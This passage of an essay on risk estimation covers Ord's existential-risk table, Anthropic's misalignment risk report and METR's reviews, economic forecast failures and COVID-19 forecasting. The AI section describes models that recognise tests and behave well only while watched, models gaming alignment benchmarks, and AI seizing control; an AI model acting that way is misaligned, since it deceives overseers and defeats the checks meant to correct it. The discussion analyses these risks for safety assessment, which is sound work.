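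Estimates based on a list of scenarios can also be too high if an assessor counts one catastrophe twice, such as by including a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus under both AI and engineered pandemics. Usually, though, the worry is that the list omits scenarios. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who set out much of the theory in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), proposed adding a single category for all scenarios not otherwise listed. Operating experience with nuclear reactors gives some idea of how likely this category is, because each year without an unlisted accident is evidence that such accidents are rare.

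### Ord's rows for unlisted risks

The philosopher Toby Ord did something similar for humanity as a whole. *The Precipice* (2020) contains a table of Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years:

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
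| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The "Other" row in Ord's table covers hazards he could name but didn't estimate individually, including nanotechnology, lasting dystopias and microbes brought back from other planets. The "Unforeseen" row is a catch-all. Together the two rows add up to 5.3%, more than a quarter of the sum of the table. Without them the total would fall to between 1 in 7 and 1 in 8.

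History offers good reason to include a row for unforeseen risks. Someone listing threats to humanity in 1920 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI, which account for nearly all the risk in Ord's named rows. A few novelists had imagined some of these, including H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in 1914. Even after a technology exists, people may not understand how it could destroy them. Scientists worked out only in the early 1980s, nearly four decades after Hiroshima, that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter.

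The specific figure of 1 in 30 is harder to justify. Reactors have a long operating record, but no comparable record exists for existential catastrophes, because nobody would survive the first one to record it. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI offer a rough guide. They average about 4.5%, so a 75% chance that one more hazard of that sort emerges would give roughly 1 in 30. But most of that average comes from AI. Without AI, the average falls to 1.7%, and the same reasoning gives about 1 in 80.

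Ord warns that any of the estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For the unforeseen row, that means a risk anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90, which seems a fair range given how little we can conclude from the evidence. Leaving the row out would still be worse, because that would amount to estimating the risk as zero.

A catch-all row works only if the named rows are clearly defined, and Ord's AI row isn't. Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI, and he doesn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. Readers who treat that figure as the whole risk from AI may be leaving out some of these dangers, but adding them separately may count them twice.

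### Low estimates from tests that could miss a high risk

AI companies now publish risk assessments of systems they are already using. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its conclusion on eight claims. Among other things, it considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment.

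Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence without collecting their own.

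This omission concerns how well test results reflect what is true of the model. If a misaligned model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a clean result provides little evidence of safety. This differs from a missing row or a missing path, because Anthropic's list includes both misalignment and paths from misalignment to harm.

Suppose an assessor initially gives a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the probability to 2.4%. If they catch only 30%, it lowers the probability to 15%. An assessor who thinks both detection rates are equally likely should settle on about 9%. This treats the detection rate as an uncertain parameter like any other. The serious error is to keep it fixed at 90% while models get better at recognising tests. Running more tests won't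 help much if the same ability to recognise tests defeats all of them, much as one fire disabled several safety systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant.

Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation the possibility that models are aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' training may simply have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra, who now works with METR, adds that the field has no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control.

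This error can go unnoticed while models have limited capabilities. Suppose a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards fail half the time. If the probability of misalignment is 2.4%, the risk is about 0.01%; if it is 15%, the risk is about 0.08%. Both are low, although estimates this small should also allow for a mistake in the argument behind them. If later models have a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risks rise to 0.6% and nearly 4%. The weak tests that made little difference to the verdict on the earlier model would therefore matter much more for its successor.

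METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on limited capabilities in agreeing with Anthropic, and acknowledged that misaligned reasoning might have gone undetected. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was. Conclusions that depend on limited capabilities can quickly become outdated. The limitations Anthropic lists include sudden changes in capability as models grow, and Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI systems might start improving their successors much faster.

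Another of Anthropic's eight claims is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to saying that its list of paths is complete enough. METR had found a path missing from a different part of an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and noted that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could automate all of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, still considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

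## Structural breaks that economic models missed

Few AI forecasts have resolved, so most of the evidence on how models fail after a structural break comes from other fields. Economists have one of the longest records. Central banks publish forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation several times a year, compare them with the outcomes, and sometimes explain publicly what went wrong.

### Relations that change with policy

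In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a relation estimated under one policy can change when the policy does. The standard example is the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment. A simple version is

inflation = expected inflation − φ × slack

Slack is the economy's unused capacity, such as people without jobs, and φ measures how strongly slack holds inflation down. Suppose φ is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. If the government holds unemployment two points below its normal rate, slack is −2 and inflation is 3%. A model fitted to years when people always expected 2% would imply that the government could keep unemployment two points lower permanently by accepting one extra point of inflation. But if the government does this every year, people come to expect 3%, and the same unemployment rate then produces 4% inflation.

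This argument, the Lucas critique, was a warning against using the large models of the time to choose policies. Many economists responded by modelling the decisions of households and firms directly, hoping that tastes and technology would stay the same when policy changed.

David Hendry and Michael Clements, who study why economic forecasts fail, are less convinced that the critique matters much in practice. In *Economic Forecasting* (2001), they cite a lack of empirical evidence for it. They suggest this could be because people who predict inflation with simple rules that adjust to recent data may keep the same rules after a policy change. They also doubt that more economic theory would improve forecasts, because they think most failures have a different cause.

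### Shifts in a long-run mean

The older theory of forecasting assumed that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure hardly changes. If so, the model that best explains the past should also forecast best, and its past errors should show how large its future errors are likely to be. Hendry and Clements instead assume that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift suddenly. They list nine sources of forecast error, including bad data, badly estimated parameters and missing variables. The most damaging is a shift in a model's fixed terms, its intercepts and trends, which set the level a series returns to in the model.

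Suppose a series moves halfway back to a mean of 2 each period, apart from some random noise:

next value = 1 + ½ × current value + noise

The mean then moves to 6, so the 1 in this equation becomes a 3. A forecaster who hasn't noticed keeps using the old equation. Without noise, the outcomes and forecasts look like this:

| Period after the shift | Outcome | Old model's forecast | Error | Forecast with the last error added |
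|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 5.75 |
| Once settled | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The old model is off by 2 every period. From the second period on, it also forecasts a fall every time, even while the series is rising, because it treats any value above 2 as temporary.

The last column shows an intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds the most recent error to the next forecast. This removes the bias one period after the shift, but it also adds noise, because the most recent error contains that period's noise as well as the shift. If the noise has variance v, the average squared error is 4 + v without the correction and 2v with it, so the correction helps only when v is below 4. When v is 1, it cuts the average squared error from 5 to 2, but when v is 9, it raises the error from 13 to 18. If the mean never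 moved, the correction doubles the error variance.

A forecaster can also add only part of the last error. When v is 4, adding half of it gives an average squared error of 6, compared with 8 for either a full correction or none. Averaging the last four errors also reduces the added noise, but it takes four periods to remove the whole bias. None of these methods helps with a shift that happens after the forecast is issued.

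Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, used a similar simulated series to find out which mistakes cause lasting forecast failure. They left out a relevant variable and halved the parameter that governs how strongly each value depends on the previous one, and the forecasts stayed acceptable with the long-run mean at zero throughout. They then repeated the parameter change in a series with a non-zero intercept, where it lowered the long-run mean from 50 to 17. The forecasts failed badly, even though the model had been correct before the change. Finally, they left out the variable, halved the parameter and raised the intercept fivefold, with values chosen to keep the mean at 100. The forecasts held up even though almost everything in the model was now wrong.

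These simulations help explain why simple methods often do well in forecasting competitions. Someone who always forecasts "the same as last time" for the series above will be right on average once the series settles at 6. When there is no shift, this rule's error variance is only a third higher than the true model's. Hendry and Clements stress that such methods succeed because they adapt quickly. A fixed straight-line trend is just as simple but forecasts badly after a shift.

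### The Great Recession

*The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter 2011) reviews the forecasting record of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In October 2007, the bank's economists forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. Based on forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006, there was a 70% chance that growth would be between 1.3% and 3.9%. The economy shrank by 3.3%, according to the estimate available in 2011.

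The unemployment forecast was further off. In April 2008 the bank's economists could expect a 70% chance that their forecast for late 2009 would be within 0.7 percentage points of the actual rate. It missed by 4.4 points, or more than six million people. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, this one would have been six standard deviations from zero, and the probability of an error at least that large in that direction would have been about one in a billion.

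The recession was possible in such a model, but the probability the model assigned to it was far too low to be useful. Most of the forecast errors used to calculate the range came from the Great Moderation, two decades in which the US economy was unusually steady. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) tried to quantify how much those calm years helped make the recession look nearly impossible.

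Larger shocks would have widened the range, but they would not have explained how trouble in the housing market could do so much damage. Potter identifies three failures of analysis:

- The bank's economists had studied the rise in house prices and found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so they played down the risk of a large fall.
- They paid too little attention to the rapid growth of new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because they assumed that markets were efficient.
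- They gave too little weight to the feedback between the financial system and the rest of the economy, in which losses at banks reduce lending, and the resulting slump causes more losses.

The second failure involved variables that the bank's economists could have examined, and the third involved a missing mechanism, which seems to have mattered more. In a reply to readers, Potter noted that very few economists who assumed there would be a recession predicted one so deep, which bad luck with timing can't explain.

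Potter considers complacency the biggest failure, and quotes a 1997 warning from two Goldman Sachs economists that long periods of growth encourage borrowing and carelessness, which make the eventual recession worse. This resembles the Lucas critique, because years of stability changed how banks and borrowers behaved, so data from those years made the economy look safer than it had become.

Judgement helped the bank's economists a little. In April 2008 they saw more risk of a severe downturn than private forecasters did, but until that autumn they gave a recession as deep as the real one less than a 15% chance. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist on the bank's advisory panel, then pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as in countries that went on to suffer depressions. Taking this pattern into account raised the probability to about 50%, but by then the recession was well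 under way. Judgement had also done harm earlier, when the bank's economists required convincing evidence before worrying about house prices. Potter writes that a more robust approach would have accepted much weaker evidence.

The Bank of England made the same kind of error. Its February 2007 forecast showed steady growth to the end of 2009, and its forecast a year later showed only a slowdown. Hendry and Mizon put the fall that followed at an annual rate of 9%. They group most central-bank models with the series in the worked example because these models pull every forecast back towards an old long-run mean. They also warn that adding a variable that explains a past shift will improve forecasts only if someone can forecast that variable's own shifts. A model with a detailed banking sector might therefore have shown how bad a crisis could get without predicting when it would start.

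A model that misses a break can still be useful afterwards. Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) reports that the New York Fed's main economic model was about as accurate as private forecasters in the years after the recession. Its growth forecasts were better than the median forecast of Fed policymakers.

### The inflation surge of 2021–2022

As economies reopened after the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, prices rose much faster than forecasters expected, even after they raised their forecasts. *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) examines the International Monetary Fund's forecast errors. Weighted by the size of each economy, inflation in 2021 was 1.7 percentage points higher than the IMF had forecast that January. Koch and Noureldin had no final figures for 2022, so they measured how much the IMF raised its forecast between January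 and October, which was 3.2 points on average. In the 2010s the average error had been close to zero.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank's record with those of other forecasters. The table gives the typical error of inflation forecasts made a year ahead, in percentage points. (Precisely, it is the square root of the average squared error.)

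| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | January 2020 to March 2021 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Average of outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |

The Bank's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters, so their close agreement beforehand was little evidence that they were right.

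Koch and Noureldin use the Phillips curve to look for the cause. They found little sign that expected inflation moved much in 2021, so they set it aside. Slack was lower than forecasters thought, partly because demand recovered quickly and partly because unemployment had become a poor guide to slack. Vacancies per unemployed person showed a much tighter labour market. Shortages of parts and a switch in spending from services to goods pushed prices up further.

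The strength of the relation between growth and inflation may have changed too. Across countries in 2021, each extra point of unexpected growth went with 0.40 points of unexpected core inflation, which excludes food and energy, compared with 0.15 points before the pandemic. For a country where growth beat the forecast by two points, the old relation gives 0.3 points of unexpected core inflation, while the line fitted to the 2021 errors gives 1.4. That 1.4 includes a constant of 0.6 points, which the line gives even when growth matches the forecast. In 2022 the constant grew to 1.1 points, and the slope was no longer distinguishable from the old one. By then the error looked more like a shift in the mean than a change in slope, although the 2022 figures are revisions rather than final errors.

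Forecasters had some information that pointed to higher inflation. In advanced economies, extra government stimulus worth 10% of GDP was associated with an extra 0.7 percentage points of unexpected core inflation, and governments had announced these packages before the IMF made its forecasts. But the association disappears when Australia, Canada, the UK and the US are excluded. Countries with larger packages also didn't grow unexpectedly fast, so Koch and Noureldin conclude that forecasters had mainly underestimated the limits on supply.

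The shocks were also very large. According to Bernanke, UK gas prices rose 520% between the start of 2021 and August 2022. He thinks unusually large errors were probably inevitable, but finds serious faults in the Bank's main model, COMPASS. It has no detailed energy or financial sector, fixes long-run inflation expectations at 2%, and tends to forecast too quick a return to normal. Like the old model in the worked example, it treats high inflation as a temporary departure from a known mean.

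Economists disagree about how much the fixed expectations mattered. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank initially treated the rise in inflation as temporary because it placed too much faith in fixed expectations. This seems inconsistent with the IMF evidence that expectations barely moved in 2021. Both could be true if workers demanded higher pay to catch up with the previous year's prices while still expecting inflation to return to 2% eventually. Bernanke recommends modelling short-term and long-term expectations separately and allowing prices to drive wages. But the Bank's staff had already come to rely much less on COMPASS, and forecasters without it made similar errors, so improving the model would probably not have prevented most of the error. The surge seems to have resulted from both very large shocks and a poorly modelled mechanism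 that made inflation last.

Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, came to believe that inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models allowed, so they used their own judgement to adjust the forecasts. But each round started from the previous forecast, and staff added new judgements to the old ones. Bernanke argues that this habit can "paper over problems with the models" and make people slower to notice a structural change.

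The IMF also revised its forecasts too slowly. If forecasters use new information fully, the size of a revision shouldn't help to predict the next error. Koch and Noureldin found that it did in 21 of 54 countries, where an upward revision tended to come before another underestimate. Some caution makes sense when data are noisy, as the half-correction in the worked example shows, but these forecasters were too cautious.

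Bernanke recommends separating the causes of a forecast error by rerunning old forecasts with the true values of the inputs that forecasters took as given, such as energy prices and government policy. Any remaining error comes from the model, judgement or other shocks. The Bank's February 2021 unemployment forecast left out an extension of the government's furlough scheme, which paid wages during the pandemic. Almost everyone expected the extension, but by convention the Bank used only policies the government had already announced. Part of the resulting error came from that convention, and that part is little evidence of how well the Bank understood the labour market.

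Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, think the report exposes deep-seated failings in the Bank's forecasting, and they identify others. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts, despite their large errors, were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. Both can be true, since a forecast can be several percentage points out and still beat a simple benchmark.

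Forecasters later made the opposite error and overestimated inflation. In June 2023 the median Fed policymaker expected core inflation of 3.9% at the end of the year, but it was 3.2%, according to a commentary in Addis Fortune. An intercept correction can cause the same error. If the mean in the worked example returned from 6 to 2, a fully corrected forecast would be 2 too high in the first period.

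### What carries over to AI forecasts

AI forecasters can use Bernanke's method for separating the causes of an error. Crox in effect did so by updating the growth rates in Davidson's model first and the compute requirement second. The measured growth rates accounted for about half of the ten-year change in the forecast, and Crox's judgement about the compute requirement accounted for the rest.

The Lucas critique applies to policies that would slow AI down. Forecasters have estimated how fast algorithms improve using data from years when companies could buy as many chips as they could afford. If a government capped computation, companies might put more effort into better algorithms, or they might improve algorithms more slowly because they could run fewer experiments. A modeller who lowers the growth of computation and leaves every other parameter alone assumes that neither would happen,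 or that the two would cancel out.

Intercept correction is less useful for AI, because AI progress has no known long-run mean to return to. A break is more likely to change the rate of growth, and then correcting the level isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster corrects the level by starting from the newest system's measured time horizon, but assumes that the horizon will double every seven months when it is doubling every three and a half. The forecast will be too low by a factor of two after seven months and a factor of eight after 21.

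Noise is a problem too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of about one doubling. By the rule from the worked example, resetting the trend to match a single new system pays only if the true level has moved by more than a factor of two or so. (This treats the errors for successive systems as independent, which they aren't entirely, because METR measures them on many of the same tasks.)

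The biggest difference is that economic forecasters have many more resolved forecasts. The Bank of England bases the width of its published ranges on its errors since 2004, a record of about 80 quarterly forecasts by the time of Bernanke's review. Even that record was a poor guide to the errors of 2021 and 2022. Forecasters of an Automated Coder have no comparable record, and the milestone will arrive at most once, so they can't add last quarter's error to the next forecast. Until it arrives, they can check only intermediate quantities, such as time horizons and the growth of computation, and the relation between those quantities and the milestone may change.

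## Epidemic models that missed turning points

Epidemic forecasters find out whether they were right much sooner than AI forecasters do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams in the United States published forecasts every week and could compare them with the reported numbers within a month. The trend also changed direction several times a year, so their record covers many structural breaks.

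Many teams used compartment models. The simplest version sorts a population of N people into those who are susceptible to the disease (S), those who are infectious (I), and those who have recovered or died (R). Each day,

new infections = β × I × S / N

recoveries and deaths = γ × I

Here β is the transmission rate, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day. If β is 0.15, γ is 0.1 and nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow by about 5% a day, or fourfold in four weeks. They start to fall only after a third of the population has caught the disease, when too few susceptible people remain to sustain the growth.

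The transmission rate, β, depends on how often people meet, what governments close and which variant is circulating. If people halve their contacts, β drops from 0.15 to 0.075, and infections halve over four weeks instead of quadrupling. A forecast that held β at 0.15 would then be eight times too high, or eight times too low if instead a variant arrived that spread 50% more easily. Modellers can re-estimate β every week, but those estimates only measure past transmission. No constant β can produce both fast growth and a peak after only a few per cent of people have been infected, as happened in Wuhan in early 2020.

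### The US Forecast Hub

To collect these forecasts in a common format, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. For deaths, each team gave 23 points on its probability distribution for each place and each week ahead. The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way that policy, behaviour or the virus might change, but most teams made assumptions about these changes, whether or not they said so.

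The Hub's staff combined the teams' forecasts into an ensemble. From July 2020, they took the median of the teams' values at each quantile, so the upper end of the ensemble's 95% range was the median of the teams' upper ends.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models of weekly deaths, including the ensemble and a naive baseline, over 79 weeks. The baseline's central forecast was last week's number of deaths, with a range based on past weekly changes. Each range's score was its width plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it. Lower scores are better, so the rule penalizes both vague and overconfident forecasts. If a 50% range is 40 to 60 deaths and the outcome is 30, the score is 60, which is 20 for the width plus four times the 10-death miss. For a 95% range, the multiplier is 40.

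On this measure the ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's. One team almost matched it, but nine of the other 26 models failed to beat the baseline. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its 95% range contained 90% of outcomes, while the individual teams' ranges contained between 31% and 93%.

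Those averages include many weeks when little changed. The models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some waves, such as those in Louisiana and Michigan, the ensemble's ranges included the actual death counts, but those ranges were very wide.

Case forecasts did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. For nearly all teams, the 95% range was most reliable in the troughs between waves and failed most often when cases were changing fast. The table combines the paper's figures with those of Cramer and colleagues.

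| Forecast | When | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, ensemble | Whole evaluation, to October 2021 | 90% |
| Deaths, ensemble | Selected waves in North Dakota and Florida | Below 80% |
| Cases, ensemble, one week ahead | November 2020, as the winter wave began | Below 50% |
| Cases, forecasts generally | Growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves | Below 50% |
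| Cases, ensemble, one to four weeks ahead | December 2021, as Omicron spread | Fewer than half of places |

After the December 2021 forecasts, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts.

Deaths were easier to forecast because they follow cases by a few weeks, and nearly every team used case counts as an input. Case forecasters had no early signal as good. Only seven of 22 models beat the no-change baseline at the state level. While cases were rising or falling, the baseline's central forecast was bound to be wrong, but it still outscored most teams because its ranges were wider.

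Lopez and colleagues report that only three of the 26 case models assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Averaging helps when teams make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. It can't remove a mistake that most of them share. Suppose the tops of five teams' ranges are 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 2,500 cases, and the outcome is 2,000. The ensemble's range ends at 1,100, and the one team that allowed for a surge has no influence on it. Adding 20 more teams that hold β fixed would not help. (Other ways of pooling forecasts give an outlying team more influence.)

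Including the missing cause, changes in behaviour, did not guarantee success either. Of the three models that let behaviour change, only Columbia University's beat the baseline both nationally and for the states. Forecasters also had to predict those changes, just as they had to predict the added variable in Hendry and Mizon's economic models.

One COVID-19 case model, which combined three machine-learning models, produced 95% prediction intervals that contained the actual case count at least 90% of the time at the national, state and county levels. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so it was not tested on two of the hardest periods to forecast.

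Australian forecasters had the same difficulty as those in the United States. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, they struggled with the timing of turning points, and their ensemble tended to forecast too few cases at the start of a wave and too many at the peak. In the example forecasts from early 2022, the actual peaks still fell inside the ensemble's ranges, so wide ranges gave some protection against errors in timing.

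### A curve with only one peak

In late March 2020, before the Hub existed, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of deaths and hospital demand for every US state. The White House soon cited them. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that IHME objected to compartment models that assumed random mixing, because they ignored changes in behaviour and so predicted millions of American deaths. It instead fitted a curve to reported deaths, relying heavily on places where the epidemic had started earlier, above all Wuhan.

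The curve for total deaths was S-shaped and had three adjustable numbers: the final total, the date of fastest growth and the speed of the rise. Daily deaths in the model therefore had to follow a symmetrical bell curve. If they doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 in the two weeks before the peak, they had to fall back to 1,000 two weeks after it, to 125 after four weeks and to about 4 after six.

No setting of those three numbers could produce a plateau, a slow decline or a second wave in a state, so all of these were out-of-model events, even though they were quite likely. *Awareness-driven Behavior Changes Can Shift the Shape of Epidemics Away from Peaks* contrasts IHME's symmetrical curve with epidemics in which people respond to the danger they see, which can produce plateaus and repeated waves. If people become careful as deaths rise and relax as deaths fall, the decline need not mirror the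 rise.

By mid-April, IHME's central forecast was just over 60,000 US deaths through 4 August, with almost none after 5 May, according to *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*. The actual total passed 100,000 before the end of May.

*Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) objected on 14 April that IHME's curve had no epidemiological basis and that second waves could follow once governments eased restrictions. It also noted that IHME's ranges, though broad, left out the possibility that the model was misspecified. Readers were treating the top of the range as the worst case, but it was the upper limit for only one scenario. The forecasts were also unstable, with New York's central estimate rising from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days.

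*Learning as We Go* (2020) checked the model's forecasts of daily deaths. In the first version, between 51% and 76% of states had daily deaths outside the 95% range. The updates did not make the central forecasts more accurate.

At the end of April, IHME dropped the pure curve fit and added a compartment model, which allowed its forecasts to include second waves. In the comparison by Cramer and colleagues, a later IHME model had 21% less error than the baseline but was still overconfident, with only 59% of outcomes falling within its 95% range.

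The philosopher Andrew Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends the early model. According to the heading on IHME's website, the projections assumed "full social distancing through May 2020", which included strict stay-at-home orders in every state. The US never did this, and it had 107,000 deaths by the end of May. If the model was right, 47,000 of those deaths happened because the country did not lock down as assumed. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, had called the figures a forecast, but Schroeder thinks the documents fit a conditional projection better.

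This defence may well explain much of the error in the total. Schroeder notes that Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, which would be 36,000 at American scale. The defence explains less of the error that *Learning as We Go* reported in April. People who die of COVID-19 have usually been infected for several weeks, so most of the deaths in that comparison came from infections before or soon after the first forecast. A state's later failure to lock down could not have caused them. The lockdown assumption also applied only until the end of May, while the model showed deaths staying near zero through the summer.

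### Projections under stated assumptions

IHME projected a single scenario. In December 2020 researchers set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asked several teams to project multiple scenarios months ahead. In most rounds the organisers chose two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant would spread, and set a high and a low value for each. The teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for all four combinations.

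*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022. There was enough data to check 19 of the high–low pairs, and in 14 of these the true value fell between the two for most or all of the period. The organisers were therefore fairly good at bounding the uncertainties they had chosen.

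New variants were the main problem. In seven of the 14 rounds, a change in the dominant variant invalidated the assumptions of every scenario. Unanticipated variants became dominant a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projections. The organisers typically needed five weeks to turn scenarios into published results. Omicron appeared during one of these periods, so they cancelled that round.

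To separate bad assumptions from bad modelling, Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over and, for the remaining weeks, scored the scenarios closest to what happened. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 41% for the typical single model. Its error was 39% to 58% lower than a no-change forecast's, depending on the quantity. These results somewhat overstate the Scenario Hub's performance, because nobody knew beforehand which scenario would come closest. Even with that advantage, the ensemble's central projection identified only 24% of the periods in which numbers rose.

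Projections could fail even when their assumptions were right. The scenarios for the Delta wave of summer 2021 correctly bracketed how easily Delta would spread, but the teams missed both the timing and the size of the wave, and these were their worst results. Howerton and colleagues suggest causes outside that assumption: vaccine protection faded faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people changed their behaviour during the early-summer lull.

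For the first Omicron wave, the range of assumptions again included what happened, and this time the projections stayed accurate for three months. They were even more accurate than four-week-ahead forecasts of cases and hospital admissions. The organisers had early data from South Africa, and behaviour stayed fairly stable.

After Omicron, the organisers stopped relying on known variants and included a hypothetical one that could escape existing immunity. No later variant invalidated those scenarios. The first round of these scenarios still went badly, because small differences in how teams modelled fading immunity produced very different results. The last three rounds correctly projected further waves and their approximate size, but were less accurate on timing. Scenarios based on a broad category of event thus stayed useful for longer than those based on specific variants.

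A scenario can also be useful without coming true. In 2022, US health officials used two rounds of projections when deciding whom to offer updated boosters. They needed to know how much difference the boosters would make, and an error that affects the projections with and without boosters equally cancels out when the two are compared.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People act on epidemic forecasts, and their actions can change the course of the epidemic, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections showing that, without strict measures, demand for critical-care beds in the UK would far exceed supply. The government changed its strategy at once and adopted almost all of the team's recommendations within days. Critics later called the model too pessimistic because the projected disaster hadn't happened.

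Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) reply in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the team projected disaster only if the government did not take stricter measures. The team had also projected what would happen with those measures in place. Persuading the government to act changed which projection applied, but it did not make either projection wrong.

A forecast can also undermine itself by changing people's behaviour, even when it states the policy it assumes. Frightening numbers may lead people to see fewer friends than the rules allow, and reassuring numbers may lead them to see more. The effectiveness of distancing, one of the quantities to which the Imperial model was most sensitive, then depends partly on what the modellers publish.

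In principle, forecasters can allow for this. Suppose 1,000 people will die if nobody sees a forecast, and each death in a published forecast makes people careful enough to prevent half a death. A forecast of 1,000 leads to 500 deaths and looks twice too high. To be right after publication, a forecast F must satisfy

F = 1,000 − ½F

which gives 667. Van Basshuysen and colleagues note that social scientists have worked on this idea since the 1950s. The difficulty is knowing the "half", since people's reactions vary and fade as they tire of restrictions.

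Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, points out that this defence could protect any bad model from the evidence. A modeller whose forecast was far too high can always say it would have been right if nobody had reacted, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

The defence is therefore convincing only when other evidence supports it. The forecaster should have stated the assumption beforehand, data on movement or policy should show that it failed, and the forecast should have missed in the direction that the reaction would cause. The strongest test is to rerun the model with the behaviour that occurred, as Bernanke recommends for economic forecasts, and see how much of the error disappears.

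By these standards, the Imperial team has a good defence and IHME has a partial one. The Forecast Hub's teams have little excuse for their worst misses. The Hub had asked them to allow for changes in behaviour, including any that their own forecasts caused. If alarming forecasts had made people careful, those forecasts should have turned out too high, but they were too low as waves grew. Low forecasts might have encouraged people to relax, but in November 2020 the ensemble was failing even one week ahead, which left very little time for people to read a forecast, change their behaviour, catch the disease and be counted.

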